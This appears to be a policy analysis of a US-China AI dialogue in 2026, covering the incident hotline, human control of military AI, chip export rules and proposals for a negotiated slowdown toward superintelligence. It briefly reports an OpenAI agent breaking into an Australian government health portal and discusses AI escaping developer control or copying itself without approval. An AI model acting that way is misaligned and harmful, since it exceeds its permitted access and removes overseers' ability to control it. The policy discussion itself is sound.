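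The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The difference does little harm while both governments mean AI in general, but a treaty to limit superintelligence in the narrower sense would need a precise definition or a different word.

Neither passage mentions a pause, a limit on AI's capabilities or inspections. Apart from the item on AI, the Chinese list includes a promise that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as lacking major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

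American officials made clear that they did not want the dialogue to lead much further. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, wrote that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reported. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A treaty with inspectors and binding limits looks much like what Kratsios ruled out. But the United States has negotiated bilateral arms treaties without accepting a world authority, so his objection leaves some room for a deal between the two countries alone.

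### What would count as an incident

Some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it is unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that by mid-November, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

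The definition of an AI incident matters because governments have more reason to report some kinds than others. If an American company's agents attack Chinese computers by accident, a quick call could persuade Beijing that Washington didn't order the attack. Both governments gain from that call, so they are likely to make it. A government has less reason to report that someone has stolen a model, because that would admit a weakness. It has even less reason to report that a model in training has become dangerously capable, because that would tell its rival how far ahead it is. Yet this last warning would be the most useful for stopping superintelligence in time.

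Governments also can't pass on what companies haven't told them. In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, but the government didn't learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). If the portal had been Chinese, Washington would have had nothing to report to Beijing over a hotline for three months unless OpenAI had told American officials sooner.

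Even a well-designed channel fails if no one answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI channel would be more reliable if both sides agreed in advance that certain events required a call and a reply within a fixed time, and practised using it with invented incidents.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

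The second exchange was due in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18–19 November, would advance the dialogue, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the planned exchanges involved no commitment to slow AI development.

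Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent announced an understanding on military AI afterwards. It is less clear whether the dialogue itself held a separate session. On 24 November, after the summit, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next exchange as scheduled for November (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), or "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). There is no clear public sign of an agreed testing standard, a definition of an incident or a working channel. The November round may have consisted only of the leaders' discussion, or officials may have met without announcing it.

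Xi and Trump could soon have another chance to agree on something more demanding. According to the Chinese list from September, Xi intends to attend the G20 summit that the United States is hosting in December. That would be their fourth meeting in 2026, an unusually high number.

### Human involvement in military decisions

Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (Faisal 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*). Bessent called the agreement one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia and said it was unrelated to the two countries' competition over AI.

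In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader, also covering conventional weapons and perhaps cyberattacks. But it is known mainly from Bessent's interview, and his two sentences differ in scope, with the first covering "any" military decision and the second only "major" actions. Under the second, an AI might be allowed to shoot down a drone or break into a computer network on its own.

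Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. "Involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who has three seconds to approve each target an AI proposes is involved even though the AI is effectively making the decision. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

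The understanding could still make an accidental war less likely. If each side believed that a person had to approve any major attack, it would have slightly less reason to treat unusual ship movements or a burst of hacking as the start of one. But the understanding does very little about superintelligence, since a company could build one without connecting it to a weapon. Requiring human approval also would not restrain an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

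### The chip rule and China's dependence on foreign computing

While the leaders were preparing these promises, the United States was making it harder for Chinese companies to train AI. Earlier controls had focused on shipments of chips to China, so Chinese companies rented computing power from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November, the second day of the APEC summit, restricts much of this renting. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026).

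At least one leading Chinese developer depends heavily on such access. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot may want to stress the damage to get the rule changed, or play it down to reassure investors, so the direction of any bias is hard to guess. In early December, Congress was considering still stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*.

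China objects to cooperation on these terms. A week before the rule took effect, the state newspaper China Daily (2026) supported the dialogue in an editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("US-China dialogue and cooperation on AI help to manage risks"). But it accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology exports to China. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators generally expect tighter controls to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

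The rule has mixed effects on the chances of a deal. It slows Chinese developers, which would let the United States pause for longer without losing its lead. The United States could also offer to relax it in exchange for inspections. But if China made all its own chips, it would have less to gain from that offer, and foreign inspectors would know less about how many chips it had. The controls are therefore most useful in negotiations over the next few years, before Chinese manufacturers catch up.

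### The size of the American lead

Nobody has measured the lead precisely. In late 2026 the best models whose weights anyone could download were Chinese, and they were some months behind the best American models. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was first among them on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Alibaba has claimed that its latest model, whose weights are private, rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The earlier estimates by Bostrom and by Scher and colleagues were similar, ranging from a few months to about six.

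Comparisons of public models probably understate the American lead, because American companies have stronger models they haven't released. But a single theft could erase that lead.

Automated research could also widen the lead. If an American company is six months ahead and AI doubles its pace, as METR found at Anthropic, it will make two years' worth of progress in the next year. If its Chinese rival continues at the old pace, the gap will grow to 18 months of work at the rival's speed. Chinese companies also use AI in their research, so the real effect is probably smaller. A longer lead would let the United States slow down for longer, but it could make Washington less willing to accept a deal.

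### How Chinese officials and experts describe the danger

Chinese leaders talk about controlling AI much more than about stopping it. In Washington, Xi called for the talks to continue and for joint efforts to prevent the "misuse or malicious use" of AI, ChinaTechNews reported. Two days later Vice-President Han Zheng told the United Nations that AI development should be "people-centered". Misuse means harm by people who use AI for bad purposes, whereas the main fear about superintelligence is that it will pursue its own aims, whatever its users intend.

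When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese officials and state-backed media accused him of "fearmongering" to help the United States win. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China. This suspicion on both sides is a very bad starting point for a trust dilemma, in which both governments have to believe in the danger and in each other's willingness to stop.

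Both governments softened their language around the summit. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported a Chinese spokesperson as saying that Beijing was willing to continue the official dialogue. State newspapers also published the views of people who support cooperation, as in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). Such articles show what the Chinese government is happy for foreigners to read, which is useful but weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

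Some Chinese scientists have gone much further than their government. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and agreed on several "red lines" for AI. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Andrew Yao, one of China's best-known computer scientists, was among those who signed. That rule would apply directly to recursive self-improvement, but a company could still use AI for most of its research as long as people approved each step. Governments would therefore have to decide how much human involvement was enough, as they would with the Shenzhen understanding.

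In Caixin, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue next take up the more modest topic of what developers must do before they release a system. This would suit both governments, since each already has some models checked before release. But such requirements, like the existing rules, would not cover models that companies use only for their own research.

On this evidence, Beijing might accept shared tests and emergency procedures fairly soon. There is little sign that it would accept a cap on capability, but Washington hasn't proposed one. China's response to a serious American proposal would be better evidence of its position than editorials are.

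### The United Nations, Europe and other states

The United Nations has no power to limit AI development. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly dialogue on governing AI. The panel can assess evidence but can't tell governments what to do. If most countries trusted it, it could help them agree that AI had reached a dangerous level, which is one of the hardest judgements in any plan that waits for a trigger before imposing controls. The United States rejects global governance, so a larger UN role is unlikely for now. Stan reported that the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI.

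China has been more active among countries outside the West. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Times. These countries could later support rules that China favours. They could equally become a market for Chinese chips and models beyond the reach of American controls, which would make the world's computing power harder to track.

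The European Union has binding rules for large models, but few of the companies closest to AGI are European. Europe's strongest influence on superintelligence probably comes from the Dutch company ASML, which builds chip-making machines. Taiwan has similar influence through TSMC. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan was a party to the September agreement, though a register of new chips would hardly work without them.

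Other countries also have an interest in the incident channel. The portal that OpenAI's agent entered was in Australia, which is not part of an arrangement between Washington and Beijing. Including more countries would protect more people but also spread sensitive details about new models. The two governments could start with a channel between themselves and promise to pass on warnings to any country under attack.

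### Whether an American slowdown would be enough

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want AI to advance more slowly, but they disagree about China's role. In November Amodei rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also believed that AI would bring great benefits and that companies could build it safely, and wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His September plan allowed for coordination with authoritarian governments, but he hoped a coordinated slowdown among companies would gain time without giving up the American lead.

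Lifland noticed that Amodei said little about international coordination in November, and inferred that Amodei thought a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. Lifland doesn't think researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. He concludes that the United States probably can't gain enough time without an agreement with China.

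A simple calculation shows how much time a slowdown in one country could gain. Suppose an American company needs D months to reach superintelligence at its normal pace, and its Chinese rival needs D + L months, where L is the American lead. If export controls or other measures slow the rival to a fraction c of its normal pace, it will arrive after (D + L)/c months. The American company can take almost that long and still finish first. The time it gains by slowing down is therefore at most

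(D + L)/c − D

The table assumes that D is 12 months.

| American lead | China at full pace | China at three-quarters pace | China at half pace | China at a quarter of its pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 8 months | 18 months | 4 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 2 years | 5 years |
| 12 months | 12 months | 20 months | 3 years | 7 years |

If China continues at full pace, an American slowdown can gain no more time than the American lead. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but with a six-month lead, the United States could gain that much only by also slowing China to between three-quarters and half of its normal pace. Moonshot's warning about its release schedule suggests that losing foreign computing might slow it by about half. But Moonshot is one company, and Chinese chips would gradually replace the foreign ones. To gain five years, the United States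 would have to keep all Chinese development at a quarter of its normal pace for six years.

These are upper limits because they assume that the American company uses up its whole lead. In the 2013 race model, a developer with no lead can take almost no safety precautions without falling behind. A careful government would keep some of the lead in reserve and so gain less time.

The calculation supports Lifland's view that an American slowdown can't gain many years by itself, but it doesn't show that safety needs many years. If a year of hard work on current models would make the risk very low, Amodei's plan might be enough, provided that export controls also slow China. Nobody has good evidence on how long the work will take. It would be worse for Amodei to be wrong than Lifland, because a company would then build a superintelligence that nobody can control. If Lifland is wrong, the world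 waits longer than necessary for the benefits of superintelligence, and people die of diseases it might have cured.

Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is also reasonable. If China built a controllable superintelligence first, its government could have power over everyone else for a very long time. A verified agreement would address that danger, because China would have to stop too. His argument is therefore stronger against a pause that only democracies observe than against the international deal that Lifland prefers.

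### The AI Futures Project's plans

Lifland proposes that the United States and its companies act in this order:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that they are serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland gives two models for the deal: Plan A, from the *AI 2040* website, and Plan S, which is MIRI's draft treaty.
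3. Fall back on Plan B only if the negotiations fail and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race whatever happens. Under Plan B, American development resumes as slowly as it can without losing to China, while the United States tries to slow China down.

The aim throughout is to stop anyone from building AI that could threaten human existence until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely.

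The first plan assumes that China would see an American pause as sincere. A pause that cost American companies billions of dollars would be harder to dismiss as a trick than Amodei's essay was. But if the chip controls stayed in place, China might suspect that the United States was only waiting for them to take effect. The United States could address that suspicion by offering inspectors access to its own idle data centres before asking for access to China's.

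The plan also assumes that talks can move much faster than usual. A six-month lead would allow a pause of only six months, far less than the four years Guest expected negotiations to take. The two countries would therefore need at least a temporary arrangement within those six months. The dialogue has been slow. Two months after agreeing on an incident channel, the governments hadn't publicly defined an incident.

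The result of the calculation above doesn't depend on when the United States uses its lead, so a pause for negotiations wastes no time if safety researchers keep working throughout. But the pause uses up time that the United States could otherwise have spent just before superintelligence, when Bostrom expected safety research to be most productive. If the talks failed after six months, the United States would begin Plan B with no lead over China.

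Plan B assumes that American officials can tell when China is determined to race. That may be difficult, because a government might refuse the first offer to get better terms even if it wanted a deal, or keep talking to gain time even if it wanted to race. Small, verifiable steps would be better evidence than statements. If China refused even to test monitoring equipment with the United States or to admit inspectors to one data centre, American officials would have good reason to doubt that it would accept a treaty.

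The plan also needs ways to slow China that don't start a war. Export controls already exist, and better security at American companies would make their models harder to steal. Sabotage might slow China more, but it could lead to the escalation that critics of deterrence fear. Every success in slowing China would also give it more reason to hide its projects, which would make a later agreement harder to verify.

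The two plans partly conflict. Washington has to threaten to slow China down if talks fail, but the more it slows China down beforehand, the less China will trust its offer. Export controls can serve both plans if the United States says clearly what China would have to do to get them lifted. The November rule requires licences, so in principle American officials could approve computing power for Chinese companies that accepted inspections.

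The current White House supports neither plan. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, and his administration has let companies set the pace of development. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible, and for now he is right about the politics. But he argues for stronger legislation than the White House has accepted, so current politics can't be a decisive objection to Lifland's plans either.

### What control of superintelligence would require

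The table lists what an effective agreement between the two countries would need and how much of it was in place in early December 2026.

| Requirement | Status | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | Exist | Held in September, with a second exchange due in November |
| A channel for emergencies | Under discussion | Agreed in principle, with no public definition of an incident |
| Shared ways of testing models | Under discussion | Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods |
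| Human control of military AI | Under discussion | An understanding between the leaders, with key terms undefined |
| A common definition of superintelligence | Absent | The US government uses the term for all AI |
| A limit on capability or computing power, with a trigger | Absent | Researchers and companies have proposed several |
| Laws that let each government stop training | Under discussion in the United States | Amodei has proposed such a power |
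| An international register of AI chips | Absent | Manufacturers and distributors hold much of the data |
| Inspectors in both countries' data centres | Absent | Anthropic has promised access to outside evaluators |
| Monitoring equipment that both sides trust | Absent | Researchers have tested some methods on a small scale |
| Joint action against cheating and non-members | Absent | The United States uses chip controls for its own policy |
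| Conditions for ending a pause | Absent | MIRI's draft and Amodei's proposals include some |

Officials could use the existing dialogue to supply several of the missing items without slowing either country down. They could define what counts as an incident, agree on a few dangerous capabilities to test for, and let engineers from both countries try out monitoring equipment in a neutral data centre. None of this would require Trump or Xi to accept that superintelligence is likely to be dangerous.

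A chip register would be harder to agree on. China may have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips, and it would be unlikely to list them if it expected the United States to demand them back or punish the companies that bought them. The United States would probably have to forgive export control violations involving any chips that China declared, in return for knowing where those chips are.
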